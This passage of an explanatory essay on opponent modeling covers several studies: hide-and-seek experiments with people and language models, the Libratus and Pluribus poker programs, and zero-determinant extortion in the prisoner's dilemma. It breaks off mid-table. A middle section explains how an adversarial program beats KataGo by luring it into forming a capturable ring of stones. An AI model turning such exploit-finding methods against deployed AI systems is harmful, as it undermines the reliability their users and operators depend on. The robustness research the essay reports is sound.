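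Every participant played all four programs in two settings. In one, the instructions described hide-and-seek against "four different players", and participants sat in a room with others doing the same task, so they would naturally assume the players were human. In the other, they chose between two slot machines. The programs and the feedback worked the same way in both settings.

In the hide-and-seek setting, people won 1.79 more rounds per match than they lost (p = 0.008). In the casino setting, they lost 1.28 more than they won (p = 0.047). That is roughly 31 wins out of 60 in hide-and-seek and 29 in the casino, so on these figures the effect is real but small. People who thought they were playing hide-and-seek beat every program except order 2, with which they broke even. In the casino setting, they lost to orders 1 and 2, broke even with order 0 and beat only the program that ignored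 them.

Their choices changed too. At the slot machines, people tended to repeat their own last choice and to pick whichever machine had just paid out. An order-1 hider exploits the second habit by predicting that the seeker will look where it last hid. In hide-and-seek, people switched more often. Devaine and colleagues compared 14 models of how people might be choosing. Recursive models fitted best in hide-and-seek, with order 2 about twice as common as order 1, while models that involve no beliefs fitted better at the slot machines.

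Modeling minds may have made the difference, but the design leaves other explanations open. Participants played hide-and-seek first, so they may have been tired by the time they reached the casino, although they did equally well in both settings against the program that didn't react to their choices, which counts against fatigue. A more serious problem is that nothing suggested to participants that a slot machine might react to what they chose. If they had been warned of a hidden rule, they might have done better without thinking about minds at all, and Devaine and colleagues concede that they can't rule this out.

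Devaine and colleagues found that a weighted combination of both players' recent moves predicted between 72% and 86% of the programs' choices, depending on the program's order. In principle, participants could have won by learning the right weights, without attributing beliefs to anyone. But they showed hardly any sign of such learning over 60 rounds. This suggests that modeling may be a useful shortcut, because someone who assumes that the opponent is trying to predict them already has a good idea of which patterns to expect and needs fewer rounds to find them.

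Participants also took three tests of theory of mind, an empathy questionnaire and three tests of skills such as working memory. None of these scores predicted their winnings, but with 26 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate link. A later brain-imaging study, *A neural signature of adaptive mentalization*, found that most participants adapted their strategies when their opponents became more or less sophisticated, though some adapted much better than others.

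### Do language models track what the opponent expects?

An artificial opponent's "beliefs" are numbers that researchers can read, such as a 70% chance that the other player will go to the wall next. Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) used this in *Beyond Successful Play* to test whether language models that do well at hide-and-seek track what the opponent expects. In each condition, a model played 20 matches of 50 rounds, gaining a point for each win and losing one for each defeat. It faced players of order 0, 1 and 2 and three simpler programs, without being told which one it was playing.

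Xie and colleagues scored payoff, prediction and belief tracking separately. Payoff was the number of points won in live play. For prediction, they compared the model's forecast with the true probability of the opponent's next move. For belief tracking, they compared the model's report of what the opponent expected with the number stored in the program. They took the last two scores mainly from recorded matches, where a forecast could not affect what happened next, and measured both by mean squared error. The baseline was the error from always answering 50%.

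Larger models did not reliably score higher. Against the order-2 opponent, the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 lost 4.9 points per match as seeker and 11.1 as hider, while the 72-billion-parameter version lost 13.0 and 16.1. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gained 9.0 points per match as hider when it had to write down the opponent's strategy, the opponent's likely next move and its own best reply before choosing. As seeker it gained only 1.7, which could be chance.

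Training helped more. Xie and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on examples of the right reply. Before training, it lost 13.5 points per match to the order-2 opponent as seeker and 14.4 as hider. Afterwards, it gained 2.3 as seeker and lost only 1.2 as hider. Against GPT-5.4, which it had not faced in training, it gained 1.9 as seeker but lost 14.7 as hider. Another version, trained further by reinforcement learning, scored 38.3 as seeker and 33.4 as hider, out of a possible 50, against a program that repeats winning moves and switches after losing ones. This version barely broke even against the order-2 opponent and lost to GPT-5.4 in both roles. It had learned to exploit a simple habit, which helped little against opponents that adapted in more complicated ways.

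A good payoff in this game is weak evidence of accurate prediction, because there are only two moves. Suppose the opponent will choose the tree with probability 55%. A seeker who forecasts 56% and one who forecasts 99% both search the tree and earn the same payoff, although the second forecast is far worse than a forecast of 50%. A model can therefore play better while its forecasts remain poor.

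This seems to have happened with Qwen. Xie and colleagues tested a version whose play against order 2 had also improved with training. On six recorded ten-round matches, its forecasts had an error of 0.131, compared with 0.052 for always answering 50%. Its reports of the opponent's beliefs were also worse than the baseline, with an error of 0.016 compared with 0.011. The exact figures deserve little weight because the test covered only six matches and used a different question format from live play.

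The order-2 Ben's simple rule shows that accurate prediction does not prove belief tracking either. Xie and colleagues trained another copy of the small Qwen model directly on the opponent's move probabilities. It became quite accurate when they gave it a description of the opponent's type and settings, but its error rose from 0.012 to 0.052 when it had to work from past moves instead. Further training with the description left out of half the examples reduced the error on matches without it by about a third, compared with training that always included it. Forecasts improved against orders 1 and 2 but got worse against order 0.

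GPT-5.4 was similarly better at using information about an opponent than at finding it. When Xie and colleagues gave it the exact rules by which the opponent updated its beliefs, it calculated the opponent's next-move probability almost perfectly in 52 of 54 decisions, so it could do the arithmetic. Without the rules, its reports of what the opponent expected had an error of 0.027 over 216 decisions from 24 recorded matches, about twice the error of always answering 50%. Asking it to report the opponent's belief first did not reliably improve its forecast of the next move. A predictor trained on other matches of the same kind had about a third of GPT-5.4's error when forecasting from the same histories. The histories therefore contained useful information, although the predictor had training that GPT-5.4 lacked.

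In the last test, Xie and colleagues replaced GPT-5.4's estimate of the opponent's belief with the true belief. GPT-5.4 then chose the best available move in 96.3% of decisions, up from 66.7%. It also did better with the true beliefs than with beliefs taken from other matches, so the content of the beliefs mattered, not just the presence of an extra number.

Using a supplied belief takes much less reasoning than inferring one. If a hider expects Anna at the wall, he will probably go to the tree, and she should search there. As Xie and colleagues point out, a simple rule could produce that choice, so the improvement doesn't show that GPT-5.4 was simulating the opponent's reasoning. The comparison also uses only 54 decisions from six ten-round matches, one for each combination of role and opponent. Decisions within a match are not independent. All six matches were recordings, so the opponents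 could not respond to GPT-5.4's better choices.

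## Poker programs that beat professionals without modeling them

In hide-and-seek, a player who models one layer deeper than an otherwise equal opponent often wins. The best-known poker programs worked more like Anna's coin toss. Their designers looked for a strategy that nobody could exploit, and the programs played it against top professionals with almost no attempt to learn how those opponents thought or bet.

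### What the minimax theorem guarantees

John von Neumann proved the result behind this approach in 1928, more than twenty years before Nash's more general one. Let $u(x,y)$ be Anna's expected winnings when she plays the mixed strategy $x$ and Ben plays $y$. In any two-player zero-sum game with finitely many moves,

$$\max_x \min_y u(x,y) = \min_y \max_x u(x,y).$$

On the left, Anna has to announce her strategy first and Ben picks the reply that is worst for her, so she announces whichever strategy leaves her with the most. On the right, Ben has to announce first. In matching pennies without randomness, whoever announces first loses a penny. By the theorem, announcing first is no disadvantage on average if both players may randomize.

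Poker, like some other games, favors one seat, but the players can take turns in it. If they do, a player who sticks to an equilibrium strategy can't lose on average to any opponent, though she can still lose a particular hand or have a bad week.

Bluffing shows how this works in poker. Suppose Anna and Ben have reached the last bet of a hand, with 100 chips in the pot, and Anna bets 100. Ben's hand wins if she is bluffing and loses if she isn't. He can fold, which costs him nothing more, or pay 100 to call. If a share $b$ of Anna's bets are bluffs, calling earns him on average

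$$200b - 100(1-b) = 300b - 100,$$

because a successful call wins both the pot and her bet. If one bet in three is a bluff, this comes to zero. Over three typical bets, a Ben who always calls wins 200 once and loses 100 twice, and a Ben who always folds also ends up with nothing. Anna collects 100 chips per bet on average either way.

If half of Anna's bets were bluffs, Ben could make an average of 50 chips per bet by always calling. If she never bluffed, he could always fold, and her strong hands would win only what was already in the pot. The one-in-three figure follows from the sizes of the pot and the bet, so she doesn't need to judge whether Ben is timid or suspicious.

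Ben can still lose by playing badly. If he calls with a hand too weak to beat even a bluff, he gives away 100 chips, and Anna profits without having noticed that he makes such calls.

### How Libratus worked

*Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2018) describes Libratus, a program that plays two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Each player has two private cards, both share up to five public cards, and over four rounds of betting they can bet any amount up to all their chips. The game has about $10^{161}$ decision points, too many for any computer to go through even once.

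Libratus therefore began with a smaller game that treated similar situations, such as bets of $500 and $501, as identical. This left about $10^{12}$ decision points. The program played that game against itself, starting with random play, and improved by a method called *regret minimization*. The regret for an action is how much more the program would have earned by taking it than it earned from its current mixture of actions. Suppose at some point it folds, calls and raises equally often, and these would earn 0, 20 and −40 chips. The mixture earns an average of −6.7 chips, so the regret is 6.7 for folding, 26.7 for calling and −33.3 for raising. In the simplest version of the method, the program next chooses among actions with positive regret in proportion to that regret, so it calls 80% of the time and folds 20%.

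The program plays against a copy of itself that keeps adjusting in the same way, so its regrets change, and it adds them up over many simulated hands. In a two-player zero-sum game, the average of all the strategies it has used approaches an equilibrium. Brown and Sandholm call the result the *blueprint*.

The blueprint was detailed for the first two betting rounds but coarse for the last two. From the third round on, or earlier if little of the game remained, Libratus computed a finer strategy during the hand. The obvious method, which assumes that the opponent follows the blueprint, is unreliable because a real opponent can do something else. In one scaled-down poker game, that assumption raised exploitability from 41 to 397 thousandths of a big blind (a forced bet at the start of a hand) per hand, though in another it worked very well.

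Libratus used a safer method. For each hand the opponent might hold, its calculations gave the opponent a choice between playing on against the new strategy and taking what the hand would have earned against the blueprint. It then searched for a strategy that made playing on as unattractive as possible, whatever the hand. In the same scaled-down game, this cut exploitability from 41 to about 10. The guarantee is approximate because Libratus had to estimate what each hand was worth. If no estimate is off by more than $\Delta$, exploitability is at most $2\Delta$ higher than the lowest achievable by changing only the endgames.

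Opponents could also look for weaknesses by betting amounts that the blueprint didn't include. Early in a hand, Libratus rounded such a bet to a nearby size, which made its reply slightly wrong. Each night it computed replies to the opening-round bet sizes that its opponents had used most, giving priority to those furthest from any size already in the blueprint. By morning it had added the finished replies to the blueprint.

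### The match, and why Libratus did not study its opponents

In January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four professionals who specialized in the two-player game. The four split $200,000, most of it according to how well each did. Libratus won about 17,600 big blinds, or 0.147 per hand, and finished ahead of each of them. Assuming the hands are independent, Brown and Sandholm put the probability of such a result by luck at 0.0002.

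The professionals were fully adaptive opponents who could study the program for almost three weeks and change how they played. Libratus adapted only in a limited way. It used their bets to decide which gaps in its own strategy to fill, and it filled them with replies meant to be hard for any opponent to exploit.

Sandholm (2017) explained this restraint in *Super-Human AI for Strategic Reasoning*, writing that modeling and exploiting an opponent "tends to open the agent up to counter-exploitation". For example, suppose Ben folds to 70% of Anna's bets. Each bluff then earns her an average of 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 = 40 chips, so she should bluff with every weak hand. But if half her bets are then bluffs and Ben notices, he can call every time and take 50 chips per bet from her. He might even have folded on purpose to encourage her to bluff.

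Brown and Sandholm say that Libratus avoided exploiting opponents "to a first approximation", because it made a few exceptions. When opponents had already made a costly mistake in a hand, its endgame solver could give back up to that amount in unlikely situations in order to play better in likely ones, while staying as safe as the blueprint. Libratus also modeled opponents' behavior, though only their behavior, when it used a riskier kind of overnight repair. This repair assumed that the opponent would use a particular bet size, and Libratus relied on it only against opponents who used that size most of the time.

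Playing safe means winning less from opponents' mistakes. If Ben folds 70% of the time and Anna keeps to one bluff in three, she gives up an average of 40 chips on every weak hand she could have bluffed with but didn't. Libratus could evidently forgo such winnings and still beat four specialists, who made few large mistakes. Against beginners, a player who studied them would probably win more than Libratus, and faster.

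Libratus also had an enormous amount of computing power. Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Libratus*, put the total at about 25 million core hours, roughly half of it for experiments and testing. Someone who believes that modeling is necessary between equals could therefore discount the match, because the two sides played on equal terms but with unequal resources.

### Six players and no guarantee

That objection is weaker against the program's successor, Pluribus, which played six-player poker. According to Brown and Sandholm (2019), its blueprint took eight days to compute on a single 64-core server and would have cost about $144 at the cloud prices of the time. Pluribus also had to win without von Neumann's guarantee, which doesn't extend to six players.

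Brown and Sandholm illustrate the problem with a game in which several players each pick a spot on a ring and want to be as far from the others as possible. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, but there are infinitely many. If each player computes one separately and takes a spot in it, the spots they choose are unlikely to be evenly spaced. The guarantee also fails when two players' interests partly overlap, as in the repeated dilemmas where a player can extort people by following a fixed rule.

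Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days against groups of five professionals, drawn from a pool of 13 who had each won more than $1 million at poker. The players kept the same aliases throughout, so they could track one another's habits, including the program's. Pluribus did not adapt its strategy to their tendencies, and it still won 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand (p = 0.028). In a second experiment, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of the program, which won 32 thousandths per hand (p = 0.014). These results are less decisive than the one for Libratus, but both also suggest that a program can beat professionals without modeling them.

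*Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (2018) reports that equilibrium strategies also did well in a smaller game with three players, but it does not claim that the result would carry over to other games.

Researchers still don't understand well why this works. Li and Huang (2026), in *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games*, note that nobody has a general guarantee for refining a strategy during play with three or more independent players. In two tiny three-player poker games, refinement without a safety check noticeably increased what some player could gain by deviating, in 80% of cases in one game and 12% in the other. Li and Huang proved an upper limit on this harm that a program can calculate after each refinement. A program that returned to its blueprint whenever the limit was too high avoided every harmful change. Pluribus had no such check.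 Its strategy was good enough for the people it played, but other opponents might be able to exploit it.

### Superhuman Go programs with holes in them

Even with two players, the guarantee applies only to an exact equilibrium, which programs for large games only approximate. Brown and Sandholm could calculate exploitability exactly only in games much smaller than the one Libratus played. The match therefore shows that four professionals failed to find a weakness big enough to beat Libratus in 20 days, but not how exploitable it was.

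Researchers looked for such holes in Go programs and found a very large one. KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, learns by playing against itself and is far better than any human in ordinary games. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program purely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo, using about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo itself. This adversary won over 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It still won 72% when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, which takes more than an hour on a good home computer.

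The adversary plays badly and loses to amateurs. It beats KataGo by luring it into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the strategy from the game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He also won after giving it a nine-stone head start, which would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

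This result supports opponent modeling. When KataGo plans ahead, it predicts its opponent's moves with its own network, as if it were playing itself, whereas the adversary predicts KataGo's moves with KataGo's network. Wang and colleagues tested two such predictors in an earlier adversary, which tricked KataGo into ending games too soon. Against a KataGo that searched a little before each move, the adversary won 15% of games when its predictor ignored that search and 88% when its predictor included it. This comparison comes close to isolating the effect of the model's accuracy, although the more accurate version also needed more computing. A better predictor made no such difference to the ring-capturing adversary, which already won nearly every game against opponents that searched so little.

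The model predicts moves and contains no beliefs, so it is order 0. KataGo was also easy to exploit in one respect, because its network stayed the same from game to game. The same trick could work repeatedly, whereas the professionals in the poker matches could learn from their losses.

KataGo's developer did respond, by adding positions from the attack to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested that defense and two others:

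| Defense | Against the original attack | Against a newly trained attack |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo's own training on attack positions | Defended well | Lost 56% of games (May 2024 network) |
| Nine rounds of alternately training attacker and defender | Defended well | Lost 42% of games |
| A different type of neural network (a vision transformer) | Lost 2.5% of games | Lost 78% of games |

The new attacks in the table succeeded even though the defenders searched about 65,000 positions per move. The 2.5% figure is an exception, because it comes from a lighter search. Most of the attacks were variations on the ring trick, which people can easily defend against once someone has explained it. Tseng and colleagues found that learning to stop any particular attack took little computing. In their nine-round contest, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them, yet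 an attacker trained with a fraction of the defender's computing still succeeded.

They suggested that training against a varied population of opponents might work better than self-play. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that population-based methods made programs for the fighting game Street Fighter harder to exploit than single-player training did, but a program trained to exploit them still learned to beat every one more than half the time. Results from ordinary matches are a poor guide to such weaknesses. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks in Legends of Code and Magic* (2026) found programs for a digital card game that were closely matched head to head but 28 points apart against an opponent trained to exploit them.

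KataGo is still hard to beat for people who play it normally. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it two games to one, as Kang (2026) reported in South Korea's *Electronic Times*. However, he had a two-stone head start, and *Yangcheng Evening News* (2026) reported that KataGo had only 20 seconds per move and could not think during his turns. A month later, the Chinese news site ifeng (2026) quoted Ke Jie, another leading professional, as saying that people can now beat the best Go programs by "playing dumb". He described messy play of the kind the adversaries had discovered, but the report included no game records, so it is weak evidence that the flaw still exists.

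### Modeling done in advance

Someone who thinks that beating people requires recursive modeling could reply that the poker programs did plenty of it before they played. In regret minimization, a program improves against copies of itself that are also improving against it, until they arrive at mutual best responses. This resembles climbing the levels of the number-guessing game until another step changes nothing. On this view, Libratus did its recursion on a supercomputer and then used the resulting strategy in the match.

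This is partly right, but the program calculated a long series of payoffs and regrets without attributing beliefs to anyone. The opponent in that calculation was a copy of the program or a worst-case adversary, not Jimmy Chou or any other professional it played. In the number-guessing game, a player has to know how many steps ahead the others will reason, but in two-player poker the guarantee holds however far the opponent reasons. If "modeling the opponent" includes computing a strategy that would be safe against everybody, the poker results are consistent with the claim that outmaneuvering people requires modeling them, but the claim no longer implies that the winner has to be good at reading people.

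The programs did look ahead to some extent during play. Before betting, Pluribus calculated how it would act with every hand it could be holding, so that its bet would not reveal its cards. This is close to order 1, because it concerns what an opponent could believe. But the opponent in that calculation is an imaginary observer who knows the program's strategy, and the result does not depend on how attentive the real player is. Pluribus also allowed for opponents changing strategy later in the hand. In its calculations, each opponent could switch among four ways of continuing: the blueprint and versions of it that leaned towards folding, calling or raising.

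Brown and Sandholm chose those four continuations and supplied much of the other foresight too. They expected professionals to probe unusual bet sizes, so they built the overnight repairs. They also made Libratus vary its own bet sizes between hands so its opponents had to keep adjusting. A program can benefit from these decisions without having a model of professionals.

A program can do this work in advance only if somebody can specify the game. Libratus could practice against itself because its designers could write down every legal move and what each outcome was worth. When an opponent made a bet it had not prepared for, the rules were still known, so the program could compute a reply during the hand or overnight. The calculation doesn't cover an opponent who can invent a new kind of move or who wants something the designers didn't think of.

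## A fixed rule that extorts people in a repeated dilemma

In two-player poker, one side wins what the other loses, but in many contests both sides can do well or badly together. The standard example is the *prisoner's dilemma*. Anna and Ben each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. Defecting gives a player more points whatever the other does, so in a single round two players who care only about points will both defect and get 1 each, even though both would get 3 by cooperating.

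Over many rounds, cooperation can become worthwhile because each player can respond to what the other did before. The best-known strategy for doing this is *tit for tat*: cooperate in the first round, then copy the other player's last move. It did very well in computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran in the 1980s. A player using tit for tat only has to remember the previous round. Any rule that uses only the previous round can be described by four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of that round.

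Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that some simple rules let one player force an unfair split on the other. Researchers had generally assumed that no such rule existed.

### How one player can tie the two scores together

Suppose Anna defects in the first round and then cooperates with the probabilities in the table. Each player gets 1 point when both defect, and a player's *surplus* is the number of points they get above 1.

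| Last round | Points (Anna, Ben) | Chance that Anna cooperates next | Change from her last move | Anna's surplus minus three times Ben's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3, 3 | 9/13 (0.692) | −4/13 | −4 |
| Only Anna cooperated | 0, 5 | 0 | −1 | −13 |
| Only Ben cooperated | 5, 0 | 7/13 (0.538) | +7/13 | +7 |
| Both defected | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fourth column counts Anna's last move as 1 if she cooperated and 0 if she defected, and shows how far her chance of cooperating next is above or below that. In every row, this change is exactly one-thirteenth of the number in the last column. Over a long game the changes have to cancel out, because her rate of cooperation can't keep rising past 1 or falling below 0. The last column must therefore also average zero. If $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the players' average points per round,

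$$s_A - 1 = 3(s_B - 1).$$

On a graph of Anna's score against Ben's, every possible result lies on this straight line.

The argument holds however Ben plays. He can remember the whole game, change his strategy every round or know Anna's rule, and her surplus will still be three times his. Press and Dyson proved separately that neither a longer memory nor rapid changes of strategy would help him. In a short game the relation is only approximate, but the expected error is at most 0.22 points per round after 60 rounds and 0.03 after 500.

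Press and Dyson's own proof writes the scores using determinants, which are numbers calculated from square tables. Anna controls one column of the table and can choose her probabilities so that the determinant is zero, so they called such rules *zero-determinant strategies*. For the extortionate ones, the change after each outcome is

$$\phi\,\bigl[(\text{Anna's points} - 1) - \chi\,(\text{Ben's points} - 1)\bigr].$$

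The *extortion factor* $\chi$ sets how many times as large as her opponent's surplus hers will be, and $\phi$ sets how strongly she reacts to each round. The rule in the table has $\chi = 3$ and $\phi = 1/13$. With $\chi = 1$ and $\phi = 1/5$, the formula gives tit for tat, which makes the two players' scores equal.

Other zero-determinant strategies let Anna fix Ben's score at any level from 1 to 3. If she cooperates with probability 0.99 after mutual cooperation, 0.97 after only she cooperated, 0.02 after only he did and 0.01 after mutual defection, he averages 2 points whatever he does. No zero-determinant strategy lets her fix her own score.

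Press and Dyson found these strategies through mathematics rather than by thinking about how people behave. In *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (2012), Press recalled that he was running a computer search for something else, and his program kept crashing because it relied on a player's strategy always affecting that player's own score. Dyson worked out the general equations a day later. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes agents from 2022 that learned to influence how their opponents learn and rediscovered extortion without an explicit model of the opponent's behavior.

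### Why giving in pays

Anything Ben does to raise his own surplus raises Anna's three times as much. Three ways he might play against the rule in the table give these long-run averages:

| What Ben does | Anna's points per round | Ben's points per round |
|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 1 | 1 |
| Cooperates half the time at random | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| Always cooperates | 3.73 | 1.91 |

His best response is to cooperate every time. Anna then cooperates in only 64% of rounds, so she averages more than the 3 points per round that mutual cooperation would bring, and he averages less than 2. He can end up cooperating every time without understanding any of this. Press and Dyson simulated a rule with an extortion factor of 5 against an opponent who kept making small changes to his strategy that raised his own score. In every run, the extorter ended up with the highest score she could get, 3.94 points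 per round, while he got 1.59.

A very large extortion factor, however, leaves Ben with almost no reason to cooperate. As the factor grows, Anna's best possible score approaches 4.33, but Ben's approaches 1, which he can get by always defecting.

Anna's lead follows from the arithmetic, at least with these payoffs. *Outlearning extortioners* (Chen and Fu, 2023) showed that an extorter can fall behind if one-sided cooperation gives the pair fewer points in total than mutual defection. Anna's profit, however, depends on Ben wanting points for himself and not minding that she gets more. Someone who picks this rule to make money is assuming Ben is like this, much as the designers of the poker programs supplied foresight in advance.

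### Refusing to be extorted

Press and Dyson claimed that only an opponent with a theory of mind can do better against an extorter. By this they meant an opponent who believes that Anna has a strategy and could change it in response to him. If Ben believes this, he can defect on purpose. This lowers both their scores, but he hopes she will conclude that extortion isn't working and settle for a smaller share.

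The repeated dilemma then becomes an *ultimatum game*, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other either accepts the split or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. Here, theory of mind helps the victim resist extortion. Press and Dyson advised Anna to start her rule and "go to lunch" if Ben has no theory of mind, but to stay and watch for signs of refusal if he has one. She may then have to lower the extortion factor, perhaps to 1.

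If she really has gone to lunch, though, Ben only loses points by refusing. With a correct model of Anna, he would give in. If he wrongly believes that she can be persuaded, he ends up worse off than a player who just does whatever earns him more points.

The claim that resistance requires theory of mind is also too strong. The mathematician Shulman (2012), in *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, pointed out that tit for tat resists extortion too. A player using it against an extorter soon ends up in permanent mutual defection, which is how an indignant player would respond to an unfair ultimatum. If the extorter becomes more cooperative, tit for tat returns the cooperation, and neither response requires thinking about the extorter's mind.

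Chen and Fu found classes of fixed rules that make extortion unprofitable. Suppose Ben uses a *generous* zero-determinant rule, under which his shortfall below 3 points is always twice Anna's. If she plays fair, with an extortion factor of 1, both average 3. If she raises the factor to 2, her own score drops to 2.33, and at 3 it drops to 2.2. She still outscores Ben, who gets only 1.4, but she would score more by not extorting him. Ben can follow his rule without knowing anything about her, and it will work as long as she is the one who adapts. Press and Dyson had instead assumed that the extorter keeps a fixed rule and the victim adapts.

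A player can resist extortion without intending to. In *SODE* (2026), language models played against extortionate and generous rules modeled on those in the first experiment with people. In one sample of its reasoning, the model Qwen3 estimated that its opponent cooperated about half the time, calculated that defecting would earn 3 points that round and cooperating 1.5, and defected. It treated the opponent's chance of cooperating as fixed, regardless of its own moves. To an extorter, this defection would look much like a deliberate refusal.

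### People against extorters

In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) had 60 biology students each play 60 rounds against a computer program. They did not tell the students what kind of opponent they faced or how long the game would last. Each point was worth 10 cents. Some students played against the rule in Anna's table, and others against a milder extortionate rule or one of two generous ones. The generous programs always cooperated after mutual cooperation and sometimes cooperated after the student had defected.

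Students would have earned the most against each of the four programs by cooperating every round. If they had, the extorters would have earned more than the generous programs. But the strong and mild extorters earned 19.2 and 20.8 cents per round, while the mildly and strongly generous programs earned 23.5 and 23.7. The extorters still outscored the people they played. Students made about 13 cents per round against the strong extorter and about 28 against the strongly generous program, which earned less than they did.

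The extorters earned less because people withheld cooperation. Students cooperated in 34.2% of rounds against extorters and 67.7% against generous programs. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing an extorter never cooperated, compared with one out of 30 facing a generous program. Against the strong extorter, cooperating 10% less cost the student 1.1 cents per round and the program 2.9 cents.

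Hilbe and colleagues favored fairness as the explanation for why people cooperated less with the extortionate programs. Students playing a generous program could maximize their earnings and get an equal outcome at the same time, whereas the most profitable choice against an extorter also produced the most unequal result. More than half of the participants said afterwards that a wish for equality had affected their decisions. Sixty rounds may be too few for people to discover that cooperating with a partly random program earns them more, but that would not explain why they learned to cooperate with the generous programs, which were just as complicated and offered similar financial reasons to cooperate.

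In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2022) tested this explanation by simulating two kinds of learner against the same programs. One accepted any small change of strategy that raised its own payoff. The other switched between two aims, raising the players' combined payoff and reducing the gap between their payoffs, and gave more weight to the gap when it was large. Like people, the second kind did not cooperate fully with extorters, whereas the first kind did. People's cooperation with the strongly generous program rose from about 31% in the first three rounds to 85% in the last three, but their cooperation with the strong extorter ended at only 33%.

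The students cooperated 81.1% of the time after the program had cooperated and 22.0% of the time after it hadn't. They may have been deliberately trying to discipline an opponent they thought could change, but tit for tat produces roughly the same pattern without modeling anyone's beliefs. The simulated learner that cared about equality didn't model beliefs either. The experiment shows that people adapt in ways that make extortion less profitable, but it is weaker evidence that they do so by thinking about the extorter's mind.

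### When people know it is a computer

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, repeated the experiment with 256 students and the stronger version of each rule. They varied the number of rounds (60 or 500) and whether participants knew they were playing a computer program. In each combination, 32 participants faced an extorter and 32 faced a generous program.

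Extortion earned more than generosity only when people played 500 rounds and knew that they faced a program. In that case, extorters averaged 2.943 points per round, while generous programs averaged 2.263. Half of the extorters averaged more than 3 points, the reward for constant mutual cooperation, and the extorters' overall average in the last 60 rounds was 3.127. People's cooperation with extorters rose from 56% in the first 100 rounds to 76% in the last 100.

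Neither telling people they were playing a computer nor lengthening the game from 60 to 500 rounds was enough alone to make extortion earn more than generosity. When people knew, the extortionate and generous programs earned about the same over 60 rounds. When people did not know, the generous programs earned more at both lengths, and over 500 rounds people became less cooperative with the extortionate program.

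When people knew they were playing a computer for 500 rounds, the average scores made extortion look a little better than it was. People cooperated at similar rates with extortionate programs (68%) and generous ones (65%). The generous programs scored worse partly because they lose so much when someone refuses to cooperate. Their average score can drop as low as 0.69, while an extorter's can't fall below 1 in the long run.

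Knowing that the opponent is a machine removes two reasons to resist. People may not expect fairness from a program, the explanation Wang and colleagues emphasize. They may also see no point in punishing something that will not change its behavior, as Press and Dyson's theory would predict. The experiment can't separate these reasons, and Wang and colleagues left open whether people would treat a human with a fixed strategy the same way.

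These experiments count against the strict reading, that nobody beats responsive people without recursive modeling, because a program with no model of its opponent outscored people who could watch it and respond. But in the prisoner's dilemma, unlike in a zero-sum game, a player can outscore an opponent and still do badly. The extortionate rule could earn more or less than a generous one depending on what people believed they were playing against, so anyone choosing between the two rules would need to know what those people believed.

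### People who extort each other

Extortion can be worthwhile if earning more than the partner brings an extra reward. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (Becks and Milinski, 2019), 51 pairs of students played 49 rounds against each other. In some pairs, one student could win a €10 bonus by earning at least 10% more than the partner. In others, either student could win it, and the rest had no bonus. Cooperation was 55% without a bonus and 35% with one, and average earnings fell from 23 cents per round to 19.

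Becks and Milinski identified 19 students in the bonus groups whose play resembled extortion. Their partners often defected in protest, but the extorters did not become more cooperative. Without counting the bonus, they earned less than the students who had played generously in the groups that had no bonus. With it, they earned much more. These extorters resisted pressure much as a fixed program would, because the bonus more than made up for the earnings they lost. However, their play only loosely resembled Press and Dyson's strategies, and Becks and Milinski looked for extorters only among students who had outscored their partners by at least 10%.

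Power over partners can make extortion succeed, as a bonus can. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski (2016) had one student in each group play two separate games with other students. When that student could replace a partner every ten rounds, 13 out of 29 became extorters, compared with 1 out of 17 without that power. The 13 earned 27.1 cents per game in each round, while students with the same power who didn't extort earned 22.1. The extorters' partners could still refuse to cooperate, but the few who did usually lost their place. The threat of replacement gave extorters leverage that the computer programs had lacked.

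Extorters may also need their victims to be well informed. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, used a related game in which only one of the two roles could profit from extortion. Players met a new partner each round. In the stronger role, 10 of 29 players earned more than mutual cooperation would have paid when partners could see how often a player had cooperated so far, but none of 27 did when partners could see only the player's last move. A player who cooperates three-quarters of the time can build a reputation as good enough to deal with only if others can see how often the player has cooperated overall.

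### Winning matches but losing ground

Biologists raised a different objection, that extortion would not last in an evolving population. A successful strategy spreads, so its users meet one another more often. Adami and Hintze (2012) pointed out in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* that two extorters end up defecting forever, earning 1 point each per round.

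*Win-stay, lose-shift* shows how damaging this is. A player using it repeats the last move after earning 3 or 5 points and switches after earning 0 or 1. Against the extortionate rule in Anna's table, the average scores are:

| Player | Points against an extorter | Points against win-stay, lose-shift |
|---|---|---|
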